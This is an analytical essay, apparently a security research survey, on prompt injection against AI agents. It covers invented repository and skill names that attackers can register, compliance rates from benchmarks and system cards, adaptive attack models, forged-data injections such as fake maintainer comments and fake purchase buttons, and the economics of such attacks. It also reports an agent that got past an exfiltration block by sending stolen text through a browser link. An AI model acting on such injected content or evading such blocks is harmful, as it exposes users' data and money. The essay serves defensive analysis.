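The range is 20% to 65% for coding assistants and 40% to 100% for personal assistants. Much of the variation among coding assistants comes from the first step, fetching the researchers' repository. Cursor and Copilot Chat did this in 7 of 20 trials, while Windsurf did it every time.

GPT-5.4 Codex scored lower than the Claude models on running code because it was the only one that fully inspected the skill's scripts, and it sometimes refused to run them. ZeroClaw blocked the usual command for sending data out, but the agent opened the attacker's address in the user's browser instead, with the stolen text in the link.

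These rates are rough because they come from few trials. If an attack works in 5 of 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%, and even 10 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The study also counts the second step inconsistently. For Cline, it reports 11 downloads but divides the successful attacks by all 20 trials, while for OpenClaw with Opus 4.6 it reports 8 downloads but 10 successes out of 10. The overall rates avoid most of this inconsistency.

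The researchers also measured the two steps separately. They first put a harmless copy of the real project or skill under the invented name, so that any stranger who downloaded it would get working software, and counted how often the assistants fetched it. Then they added the malicious files on their own machines and counted how often the agents acted on them. This was the responsible method, but it gave GitHub and ClawHub no chance to detect the malicious version. Spira and colleagues reply that other researchers have found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, so its checks evidently miss some.

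The coding results depend heavily on the choice of project. For the project they used, four of the six models they had queried directly gave the same free address in 76% to 87% of answers. That address averaged 57% across all six models, while no address exceeded 35% for any of the ten new projects in the larger test. The attack would probably work less often on a typical trending project, and hardly at all on one whose common wrong addresses all belong to existing accounts.

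### How the vendors replied

Spira and colleagues reported their findings between February and May 2026, and most companies thought the problem was not their responsibility. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from models and coding tools. Cursor said its bug bounty excludes prompt injection, including requests to clone an untrusted repository. Anthropic's programme excludes hallucinations and other companies' products, and OpenAI's excludes most problems with what a model writes.

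OpenClaw treats any skill that its operator installs as trusted. NanoClaw's developers pointed out that the attack stayed inside the agent's isolated container, which they had designed for this kind of failure. The container protects the rest of the computer, but not the data that the user has given the agent.

Each reply is defensible. GitHub can't know which unregistered names a model will invent, and a model's developer doesn't control who registers them. But hardly anyone has agreed to fix the risk, so users are left with it.

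A few were more receptive. Google filed a bug with the product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings or guardrails. ClawHub agreed that invented names are a supply-chain risk and was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. It also argued that registering a name isn't enough for an attack, because its automated scans block malicious releases.

### Skills that nobody has published

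In these tests, the user always asked for something that exists. People also ask an agent which skill to use, and the agent may recommend one that nobody has published. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, sent 15,000 such requests to 12 configurations (four plain models and eight agents). They counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in the skill registries or on GitHub.

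Every configuration invented names, at rates from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for a small open model, Ministral-3 8B, in the OpenCode agent. The average rate was 43.1% for questions from developer forums and 29.4% for requests based on the description of a real skill. Many of the forum questions had no matching skill, so the only correct response was to recommend nothing.

These rates don't show how often a user gets an invented name, because the study counts each distinct name once:

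rate = distinct invented names / all distinct names recommended

An assistant that recommended one real skill 99 times and one invented skill once would score 50%, because the score counts each distinct name once. Many configurations also recommended nothing for most requests. Claude Code gave no name for 91% of the requests, although about a third of the distinct names it did give were invented.

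The study's totals are also inconsistent. Its figures for the 12 configurations add up to about 18,300 invented names, but it reports only 5,669 distinct names. Overlap between configurations is far too small to explain the difference, because 93% of the distinct names appeared in only one configuration. All the systems do seem to invent names, but the exact rates are less certain.

Most of the configurations could search the web, and the prompts told the models not to guess, but search helped much less with skill names than with GitHub projects. Some of the invented names describe a task, such as working with files, and others borrow the name of a well-known code editor or ad blocker. A web search finds plenty about the task or program, but only a lookup in the skill registry would show whether anyone has published a skill under that name.

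Invented skill names are also harder to recognise than typosquats. The median name was six single-character changes away from the closest real skill name, so a filter for slight misspellings would catch few of them. Some come from other package registries, since 15% exactly match the name of a real package on PyPI or npm.

Yuan and colleagues tested how well an attacker could predict the names by giving 500 of the requests to seven configurations, ten times each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, it gave its most common invention for that request 7.8 times out of ten on average, compared with 1.5 to 2 times out of ten for open models. Across the seven configurations, the 500 most frequent names made up 57% of all the invented recommendations, and for Claude Sonnet alone, 50 names made up 96%.

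The 57% is probably much higher than a real attacker could achieve, because the experiment repeated the same 500 requests and the same names were bound to recur. Real users ask about many more things. In the full set of 15,000 requests, the 410 names that more than one configuration invented made up only 15.3% of the cases. An attacker would do better by concentrating on a few common questions and one consistent model than by trying to cover everything.

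Yuan and colleagues showed in one test that the route works. They published a harmless skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code reliably invented for one request. Claude Code recommended the name again. When they told it to install the skill, it searched GitHub, found theirs and installed it.

Models invent web addresses too. Forkast reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found about 250,000 invented domain names that nobody had registered. An attacker could buy any of them, but a model may never invent the same domain again, so the risk depends more on how often agents return to the same name than on how many names are unregistered.

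## How often do models act on malicious content once they have read it?

A model may ignore malicious content that reaches it. The compliance rate is how often the agent does what the attacker wanted once the content has reached it, and most benchmarks measure only this. In these benchmarks, researchers put the malicious text into the context themselves, so the results don't show how often agents come across such text in real use.

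### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Many studies use *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates environments where an agent works with tools: a bank, a travel service, the messaging program Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Hofer and colleagues now count more than 900 combinations of a user task and an injected task.

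One of their examples goes like this:

1. The user asks the agent who else is coming to a networking event.
2. The agent looks up the event in the calendar. The benchmark has put text in the entry that tells the agent to email a greeting to a stranger.
3. The agent carries on until it gives a final answer.
4. A program checks whether the simulated mailbox has sent that email.
5. The benchmark also checks whether the agent did what the user asked.

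Step 4 depends only on what happened in the environment, regardless of what the model wrote about it. An agent may say it will send the email and then get the tool call wrong. Hofer and colleagues had another model judge attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from the agent's first response. Only about half of the attacks the judge rated as successful had worked.

AgentDojo also gives the agent each injected task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to do it under attack is weak evidence that it resists injection.

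Step 5 matters because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score. Gemma3-4B, another small open model, resisted more of Hofer and colleagues' attacks than Qwen3-4B did, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Defences can also make an agent less useful. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one strict defence that stopped all their attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it.

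### Results for recent models

AI developers publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Several system cards use attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The attacks try to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission.

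*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. VentureBeat reported on the February system card for Opus 4.6 and later on the May system card for Opus 4.8.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success | Does the attacker adapt? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan set | 15 | 8.5% | No | On |
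| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attempt | 0.21% | Yes | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan set | 1 | 0.2% | Probably not | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan set | 15 | 2.0% | Probably not | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 2.09% | Yes | On |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | Unclear | Off |
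| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | Unclear | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 57.1% | Unclear | On |

"Safeguards" are protections that the developer adds around the model, such as a classifier that looks for injected instructions. In the coding test, they reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 70%.

The rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra are only roughly comparable, because the two developers get different results for the same model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, Anthropic reports 20.0% within 15 attempts and OpenAI reports 27.0%, perhaps because they used different selections of attacks or different settings. The gap between Astra and Opus 5 is proportionally larger, so Opus 5 probably did resist these attacks better, though it is hard to tell by how much.

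The published comparisons for Google's models are older. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a Gray Swan test from around November 2025. Attacks on models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time, presumably after 100 attempts, compared with 63% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3%. People designed the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample, and an attacker may try something the designers didn't think of. It is still a very good result, and it would be wrong to describe current models as helpless against injected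 instructions.

### From one attempt to many

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 5, *p* is 0.2%, so a single attempt fails with probability 0.998. All 15 attempts fail with probability 0.998^15, which is about 0.970, and the attacker therefore has a 3.0% chance of at least one success. The measured figure was 2.0%. The same calculation for other Claude models shows where the formula goes wrong:

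| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success rate every time, and by a lot for large *k*. This is probably because *p* is an average across scenarios, and some are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 90 out of 100 scenarios are immune, and that each attempt works half the time in the other ten. The average success rate per attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts that the attacker will succeed within ten attempts in 40% of scenarios. The true figure is about 10%, because the attacker almost always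 succeeds within ten attempts in the ten weak scenarios and never in the other 90.

Two attacks with similar average success rates can do very different amounts of damage. Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 with text tailored to one user task and with text meant to work across many tasks. The average success rates were 4.5% and 4.7%, but the tailored text succeeded at least once on about 14% of the 80 task pairs, while the general text did so on 30%.

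Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, so *p* rises from one attempt to the next. An attacker who publishes a single page gets a new attempt each time another agent reads it, but the text is always the same. If that text works on one user of a popular agent, it will probably work on many others who give the same agent a similar request, and if it fails, it may fail on nearly all of them.

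### Attackers who adapt

A static attack uses text written before the test and left unchanged. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the model or its defences and revises the text based on what happens. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but a low attack success rate may only show that the developer has dealt with the attacks in the test. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

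*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers have to choose and release a defence first, and attackers can then design an attack specifically to beat it.

Hofer and colleagues tested how well software can write injections without a human attacker. In their more successful method, an attacker model writes several candidate injections, and the target agent runs with each one in its context. A judge model scores the agent's response from 1 to 10, and the attacker model receives the score, the response and any tool calls before it tries again. The search keeps the best candidates, up to eight at a time, and runs for at most five rounds. Hofer and colleagues ran the search four times for each target and tested each resulting injection six times.

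About 45% of injection attempts succeeded on Qwen3-4B, compared with an average of just under 5% on GPT-5. The text that worked on Qwen3-4B often just claimed to be an urgent order from an administrator. GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders, and the injections that worked on it fitted in with the user's request.

That average depends on the attacker model. The general-purpose injections succeeded against GPT-5 in 4.7% of attempts when GPT-5 was the attacker, but in only 0.4% when GPT-5-mini was. A model's measured resistance can therefore fall after release, without any change to the model, because attackers get access to a stronger attacker model.

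Attackers seem to need to practise on the model they plan to attack. Hofer and colleagues also tried a method that uses a model's weights to find odd strings of characters that trigger the behaviour the attacker wants. Strings developed on Qwen3-4B worked fairly often on larger Qwen models, but they succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hofer and colleagues call the need to query the target a meaningful barrier. It may stop someone who only has a small open model, but companies sell access to most leading models to anyone who pays.

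OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attack model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still finishing their original tasks. In a copy of an earlier public contest, using scenarios that weren't in its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Testing with human attackers alone would have made GPT-5.1 seem far safer than it was.

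GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave it a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, and it then used what it found on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker with a good enough simulation therefore doesn't necessarily need to watch the real target's failures.

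OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and Astra. Failures on indirect injections in its internal tests fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI tested on environments it had held out from training, but the models had still learned from the same kind of attacker, so these figures may understate how vulnerable the models are. The Gray Swan result for Astra suggests that they do. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be at most about 3.2%, whether or not the attempts were independent. Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5% with safeguards on, so their average success rate per attempt must have been at least 0.57%, nearly three times OpenAI's internal rate.

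Progress is also hard to track from one system card to the next because the attacker changes. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards. Three months later, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks. The higher rate seems more likely to reflect a harder test than a worse model.

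### Forged data that gives no orders

All these rates concern text that tells the model to do something. Choi and colleagues studied what they call agent data injection, in which the malicious text gives no instructions. It imitates information the agent has good reason to trust, such as the sender of an email, the author of a comment or the record of what the agent's tools have done.

Tools usually return such information in a structured format. An email might arrive as a list of labelled fields, with punctuation marking where each field begins and ends. The agent can normally trust the sender field because the email service fills it in, but the sender controls everything in the body. If the body contains text that looks like the end of one email and the start of another, the model may treat it as two emails, the second apparently from someone the user trusts.

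Choi and colleagues describe the difference from ordinary injection formally. Let *I* be the instructions, *D*ₜ the trusted data, *D*ᵤ the untrusted data and *X* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *D*ᵤ. In a successful instruction injection, the model behaves as if *X* were part of *I*:

LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *X*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *X*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ)

In a successful data injection, it behaves as if *X* were part of *D*ₜ:

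LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ, *D*ᵤ + *X*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *D*ₜ + *X*, *D*ᵤ)

The agent still does what the user asked, but with false information, like an agent that passes on a scammer's refund hotline. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a more secure kind of agent, gives the example of a payment that goes to the attacker's bank account.

The usual protection against forged punctuation is to add a marker showing that a character is ordinary text, but this doesn't reliably help with language models. A conventional program always follows the marker, whereas a language model infers the structure and can get it wrong. It often did so even when Choi and colleagues replaced the proper punctuation with unrelated symbols such as dollar signs. The completeness of the forged entry mattered more. Entries with the full expected structure succeeded in 31% to 43% of tests, compared with 12% to 20% for incomplete ones.

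Those tests asked a model a simple question about a tool's output, such as who wrote the first comment. They covered six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the data was formatted as a simplified web page, attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 93.3% against Gemini 3 Flash and 100% against GPT-5.2. The attacker didn't adapt to the individual model, and the models had no added defence.

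The researchers also demonstrated the attack on real products:

- A product review contained a fake button with the same reference number as the shop's real purchase button. Browser agents that wanted to read more reviews pressed it and bought the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.
- A comment on GitHub seemed to include a second comment by one of the project's maintainers. The user had told the agent to apply only a maintainer's fix, and the agent ran the attacker's command.
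- The description of a proposed code change contained a false record of the agent having already inspected the code. The agent approved the change without looking at the real code.

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable to the two GitHub attacks. They asked the user for permission before running a command, but the explanation they showed was based on the forged information, so a careful user might well have agreed. The fake button failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives each page element a random reference that an attacker can't predict.

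On AgentDojo, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 with no extra defences, compared with 0.2% of 935 instruction injections. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers wrote the data injections for this study and knew the format of the agent's data, while the instruction attacks were AgentDojo's existing static ones. An adaptive attacker would probably have done better than 0.2% with instructions, as Hofer and colleagues did against GPT-5, but their success rate was still only about a tenth of the 49.1% for data injections.

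This makes the low rates in the system cards less reassuring than they look. Developers have had considerable success training models to ignore instructions in outside content, but a forged sender or author isn't an instruction. A detector built to recognise injections caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks. Choi and colleagues tested models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better, but this training doesn't obviously teach a model which parts of outside content are genuine.

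### Whether pushed or pulled content works better

None of these studies isolates the effect of the delivery route. AgentDojo puts malicious text into emails, files and other tool results, and reports whether the agent acted on it. Gray Swan's categories are coding, tool use and computer use, each of which could include both pushed messages and pulled pages.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. These figures don't separate push from pull, because the indirect attacks include both emails and web pages.

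Studies of pulled content don't settle the question either. Four of the 26 models in Zscaler's test made the fraudulent payment, and personal assistants ran Spira and colleagues' planted code in 40% to 100% of trials. These attacks differ from AgentDojo's in many ways besides how the content reaches the model, and the 40% to 100% range also depends on how often the assistants fetched the planted skill.

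Models may be more likely to act on malicious content they pull in, because a malicious setup command looks normal in a project's documentation and should look odd in an unexpected email. But the sender of an email can tailor it to the recipient, which could make pushed content more effective.

Hofer and colleagues' results are indirect evidence on whether tailoring an injection to the user's task helps. Their general-purpose injections resemble a published page, whose author doesn't know what the user will ask, and their tailored ones resemble a message to a known target. Tailoring didn't raise the average success rate against GPT-5. But the general-purpose injections never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel environment, which the researchers had left out when developing them, so a published injection may fail entirely if its author guesses the wrong kind of task.

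A direct test would give the same agent the same request and the same malicious text, and vary only whether the text arrived in an inbox or through a search. Comparing emails in one environment with web pages in another wouldn't be enough, because attack success rates also differ widely between environments. On Qwen3-4B, for example, a plain injected instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in the Slack environment and almost never in the workspace or travel ones.

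## Does pulling lower the effort an attacker needs?

Spira and colleagues write that earlier attacks on real assistants each affected a single user, while theirs can reach many with "no additional effort required from the attacker". Yuan and colleagues also say that exploiting invented skill names takes minimal effort. The argument is that an attacker has to send a new malicious invitation to each victim, but only has to publish a malicious repository once.

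Neither study compares this effort with the effort a push attack takes. A simple model of attacker effort shows what must be true for pulling to lower it.

### What each route costs

A push attacker pays a set-up cost *F*, for work such as writing and testing the malicious text, and then a cost *c* for each of *N* messages. If *a* is the arrival rate and *s* the compliance rate:

push cost = *F* + *cN*

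push successes = *N* × *a* × *s*

A pull attacker pays a fixed cost *G* to choose what to publish, write it and put it online. If *V* is the number of relevant requests that users give their agents, and *h* is the share of those requests in which the agent fetches the attacker's resource:

pull cost = *G*

pull successes = *V* × *h* × *s*

So *h* is the arrival rate of a pull attack. Both attacks have the same *s* here because nobody has measured whether agents comply more often with pushed or pulled content.

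Dividing cost by successes gives the cost of each victim:

push: (*F* + *cN*) / (*N* × *a* × *s*)

pull: *G* / (*V* × *h* × *s*)

As a push attacker sends more messages, the set-up effort matters less, but each victim always takes at least *c* / (*a* × *s*) of effort. Pull has no such minimum, and the effort per victim halves every time *V* doubles. However, a pull attacker has to accept whatever demand there is, rather than choosing the volume as a push attacker does.

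### A thousand victims from one set of names

Suppose people ask Gemini CLI for trending GitHub projects 10,000 times. In Spira and colleagues' tests, it gave an address that an attacker could register in 26% of runs. In another test, it ran the planted code after 40% of downloads. Together these give

10,000 × 0.26 × 0.40 = 1,040

successful attacks. That would be a lot of victims for a one-off effort, but the calculation is only an illustration.

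The 10,000 is invented, because no public figures show how often people ask an agent for a project by name. The two rates also come from different tests. The 26% comes from 500 runs on ten new projects, while the 40% is 4 out of 10 downloads of another project, with an earlier version of Gemini CLI. Four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%, and that uncertainty alone puts the answer between roughly 440 and 1,790.

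The calculation also assumes that the attacker holds every free name the agent might produce. The 26% is an average over projects whose rates ranged from zero, for three of them, to 72%, for two. The attacker would get 2,880 victims if all 10,000 requests were for one of the projects at 72%, and none if they were for one of the projects at zero.

A web search changes the result more than any of this. Gemini CLI searched in only 74 of the 500 runs, and none of those produced an address that an attacker could register. Runs without a search produced one at a rate of 0.26 / 0.852, or about 30.5%. If an update made the agent search 95% of the time, as a newer version of Cursor CLI did with one of Google's models, *h* would fall to 0.05 × 0.305, or about 1.5%, and the attacker would have 61 victims instead of 1,040.

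Zero out of 74 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, which could add about 150 more victims. Even then, the attacker would lose about four-fifths of the victims because of a change in someone else's software.

### What the pull attacker pays

Churilov gives the only detailed cost estimate for part of *G*. Generating about 200,000 pieces of code with five models, to find the package names they invent, cost about $1,160 at list prices. Uploading a package to PyPI or npm is free.

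If *G* consisted only of the $1,160, the attack would cost $1.12 for each of the 1,040 victims. With frequent searching and only 61 victims, it would cost about $19 per victim.

The survey covered package names, not GitHub addresses, and an attacker interested in one project could spend much less. Churilov's calls averaged about half a cent each, so the 600 direct queries that Spira and colleagues made about their main test project would have cost around $3 at that price. Prices also vary widely between models. DeepSeek wrote a fifth of Churilov's code for $11, while the two Claude models wrote two-fifths for $629. An attacker who surveyed only the cheapest model would save nearly all the money but miss names that only the others invent.

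The fees for querying models are therefore a small obstacle. The estimate leaves out the attacker's time, the work of writing and testing malicious content, and whatever the attacker needs to control the victims' machines afterwards. A push attacker also needs most of these.

### The push campaign that would match it

To get the same number of victims by pushing, an attacker needs *N* × *a* × *s* to equal *V* × *h* × *s*. The compliance rate cancels out, which leaves

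*N* = *V* × *h* / *a* = 2,600 / *a*

If every message reached a model's context, 2,600 would be enough. Some won't reach it, and nobody has published what fraction of malicious email sent to assistants in bulk does, so the rates below are guesses.

The price data is only slightly better. Dark Reading's *Targeted attacks 10 times more profitable than mass campaigns* reports a Cisco calculation, now more than a decade old, that a million mass-phishing messages cost about $2,000 (0.2 cents each) and 1,000 targeted ones cost about $10,000 ($10 each).

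| | Bulk push | Tailored push |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | 0.2 cents | $10 |
| Assumed arrival rate | 1% | 50% |
| Messages needed to match 1,040 victims | 260,000 | 5,200 |
| Cost of those messages | $520 | $52,000 |
| Messages needed to match 61 victims | About 15,300 | About 305 |
| Cost of those messages | About $31 | About $3,050 |

On these numbers, pulling at $1,160 is far cheaper than writing to 5,200 people individually, but it costs more than twice as much as bulk email. The comparison depends on demand. Leaving out *F*, pulling is cheaper if

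*V* > *G* × *a* / (*c* × *h*)

With *h* at 26%, pulling needs more than about 220 requests to beat tailored messages and more than about 22,300 to beat bulk email. With frequent searching, these thresholds rise to about 3,800 and 380,000.

The 1% arrival rate for bulk email may be too high. If only one message in 10,000 got through, the bulk campaign would need 26 million messages and cost $52,000, as much as the tailored one. IT Pro's *Researchers hijack Storm botnet for spam study* reports a far lower rate for ordinary spam: researchers who took over part of a spam network sent 350 million messages in 26 days and made 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. But those recipients had to open a message, visit a shop and decide to buy something, whereas an assistant that summarises a mailbox might read the same message without its owner opening it.

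### Scalable and non-scalable attacks

Security researchers had studied this difference in costs long before there were AI agents. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users escape harm even though they neglect basic precautions. His 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks whose costs barely depend on the number of users from attacks that take effort for each one. Later, Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, wrote this as a condition. An attack is scalable if

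*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2 × *C*(*N*)

where *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* users. In other words, reaching twice as many people costs only slightly more. The cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to *N*.

A pull attack with a fixed *G* meets this condition easily. But Herley also counts email spam and self-spreading worms as scalable, alongside drive-by downloads, in which a web page attacks whoever visits it. The first two are push attacks and the last is a pull attack. The distinction between push and pull therefore doesn't match the one between scalable and non-scalable:

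| | Scalable | Non-scalable |
|---|---|---|
| **Push** | One malicious email sent to a huge list | An invitation written for a particular person |
| **Pull** | A repository at an address that many agents request | A page about software that only one company uses |

Strictly speaking, any cost per message eventually makes an attack non-scalable, so the size of *c* matters. SafeToOpen, a security vendor citing Microsoft, says the main phishing service of 2025 cost $120 to rent for ten days. That service includes things an injection attack doesn't need, but its price gives a rough value for *F*. If *c* is Cisco's 0.2 cents, going from 10,000 messages to 20,000 raises the total cost from $140 to $160, while going from one million to two million nearly doubles it, from $2,120 to $4,120.

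Cisco's price probably overstates the cost for someone who already has a spam network. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's 2010 talk, once an attacker has the infrastructure, sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million.

Some push attacks don't even need a message from the attacker for each victim. With a worm like Morris II, the victims' assistants send the later messages. If each infected mailbox infects *r* others on average, and *r* is below 1, then *N*₀ initial infections grow to

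*N*₀ / (1 − *r*)

in total. With *r* at 0.9, 100 infections become 1,000 at no further cost to the attacker, and above 1 the worm keeps spreading until it runs out of vulnerable mailboxes. Nobody has measured *r* among real users of assistants.

Spira and colleagues acknowledge that the worm was scalable. They claim that their attack, unlike the worm, reaches applications that give an attacker no direct channel and could build a botnet. This is narrower and more convincing than the claim that push attacks take effort for every victim and pull attacks don't.

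### Work that pulling does save

Against a coding agent that never opens an inbox, the main benefit of pulling is that it makes the attack possible at all.

Pulling also saves the attacker from having to find suitable victims, which Herley thinks security researchers have neglected. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and that the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make money. The attacker then has to find some visible sign that is 500 times more common among the suitable people than among everyone else:

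(1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500

An outsider can't easily tell from an email address whether its owner has an AI assistant, which tools the assistant can use, or whether the owner checks what it does.

A pull attack spares the attacker the work of choosing targets. Any agent that downloads the attacker's repository must have a download tool and a user who wants that kind of software, and it probably has a terminal too. Requests from everyone else take no effort from the attacker. A bulk emailer also avoids choosing targets, but spends resources on messages to people with no assistant. Someone who writes tailored messages would waste too much effort by sending many to the wrong people.

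A pull attacker also has some control over who the victims are through the choice of bait. A repository that imitates a cryptocurrency tool will mostly attract people who work with cryptocurrency. This is much less precise than picking a name from a company's staff list, but it takes no extra work.

### Choice of victim and timing

An attacker who wants to rob a particular person gains little by reaching a thousand strangers. In a 2010 paper, Herley argues that effort spent on individual victims is worthwhile only when they are worth far more than average and the attacker can tell who they are. A pull attacker mostly reaches ordinary users of whatever the bait imitates.

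An attack that takes less effort per victim can take more effort per dollar it brings in. In an old example from Cisco, a mass campaign caught eight people worth $2,000 each and made a profit of $14,000. A targeted campaign cost five times as much and caught only two people, but they were worth $80,000 each, and the profit was $150,000. Cisco invented both campaigns, so the exact ratio means little.

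A pull attacker also has little control over timing. Someone who wants to steal documents just before a merger can't count on an employee's agent requesting the right project that week. The attacker could study which tools the company uses and publish something to match, but pulling was supposed to avoid that kind of research on a single target.

### Demand that the attacker can't create

A push attacker who wants twice as many victims can send twice as many messages, but a pull attacker has to find another popular project or wait for more people to request the current one. Advertising the malicious repository might increase demand, but that takes effort and makes the attack look more like a push.

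Some resources could plausibly be in high demand. One of the ClawHub skills that agents kept getting wrong has 212,000 installations. ClawHub doesn't publish how many of those began with someone asking an agent for the skill by name, but if one in 20 did, that would be 10,600 requests.

With GitHub projects, the opportunity is also temporary, because models make most of their mistakes on new projects, and later models may have learned who owns those projects. To keep getting victims, the attacker has to keep finding new projects, so *G* isn't really a one-time effort.

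Herley makes a similar point about low-effort automated attacks in general. He writes that a script might find dozens of victims in a day, but there is no obvious reason it should find dozens more the next day and the day after.

### One takedown can end a pull attack

Herley points out that scalable attacks are very visible, because an attacker who reaches millions of people also alerts defenders and competitors. A planted repository is particularly exposed, since any researcher can open it and the platform can delete it.

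If the 10,000 requests arrive evenly over 30 days and GitHub removes the repository after three days, the attacker gets 104 victims instead of 1,040, and the cost per victim rises from $1.12 to about $11. If GitHub removed it on the first morning, the attacker would get almost no victims.

A package registry can also stop anyone from reusing a name. npm had put its own placeholder under 13 of the names in Churilov's study that had once hosted malware, so attackers can no longer exploit requests for those names.

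Bulk email is harder to undo in one step, because copies sit in many mailboxes run by different providers. But a push attack can also depend on a single weakness. Microsoft blocked EchoLeak for every customer at once by changing Copilot on its own servers, which protected even customers who already had such an email in their mailbox. A company can block an attack on its own assistant whether the content is pushed or pulled.

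A pull attacker can plant many resources, as the group behind FakeGit did, so that no single takedown ends the campaign. This may protect the attacker, but it means doing the work more than once.

### Turning access into money

So far, an attack has counted as successful when the agent does what the attacker wanted, but a criminal also has to make money from it. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. In their example, guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than they are worth.

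Herley reports that criminals once paid about $100 to $180 for access to a thousand hijacked computers in rich countries. At that price, access to the 1,040 victims' computers in the example would sell for between $104 and $187, and the attacker would lose about $1,000 on a $1,160 survey. Those prices are old, and a software developer's computer may hold access keys worth far more than access to an average home computer. Spira and colleagues suggest the attacker could also use the machines for ransomware, cryptocurrency mining or attacks that flood websites with traffic. But the attacker isn't guaranteed to make the $1.12 or more per victim needed to recover the cost of the survey.

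Making money can also take work for each victim. Stolen bank passwords are Herley's main example. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need people to receive the money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed, and each of these helpers is useful only once or twice. The number of helpers limits the thefts, however many passwords the thief has. If each success takes *m* of further work, the cost of a pull attack becomes

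*G* + *m* × *V* × *h* × *s*

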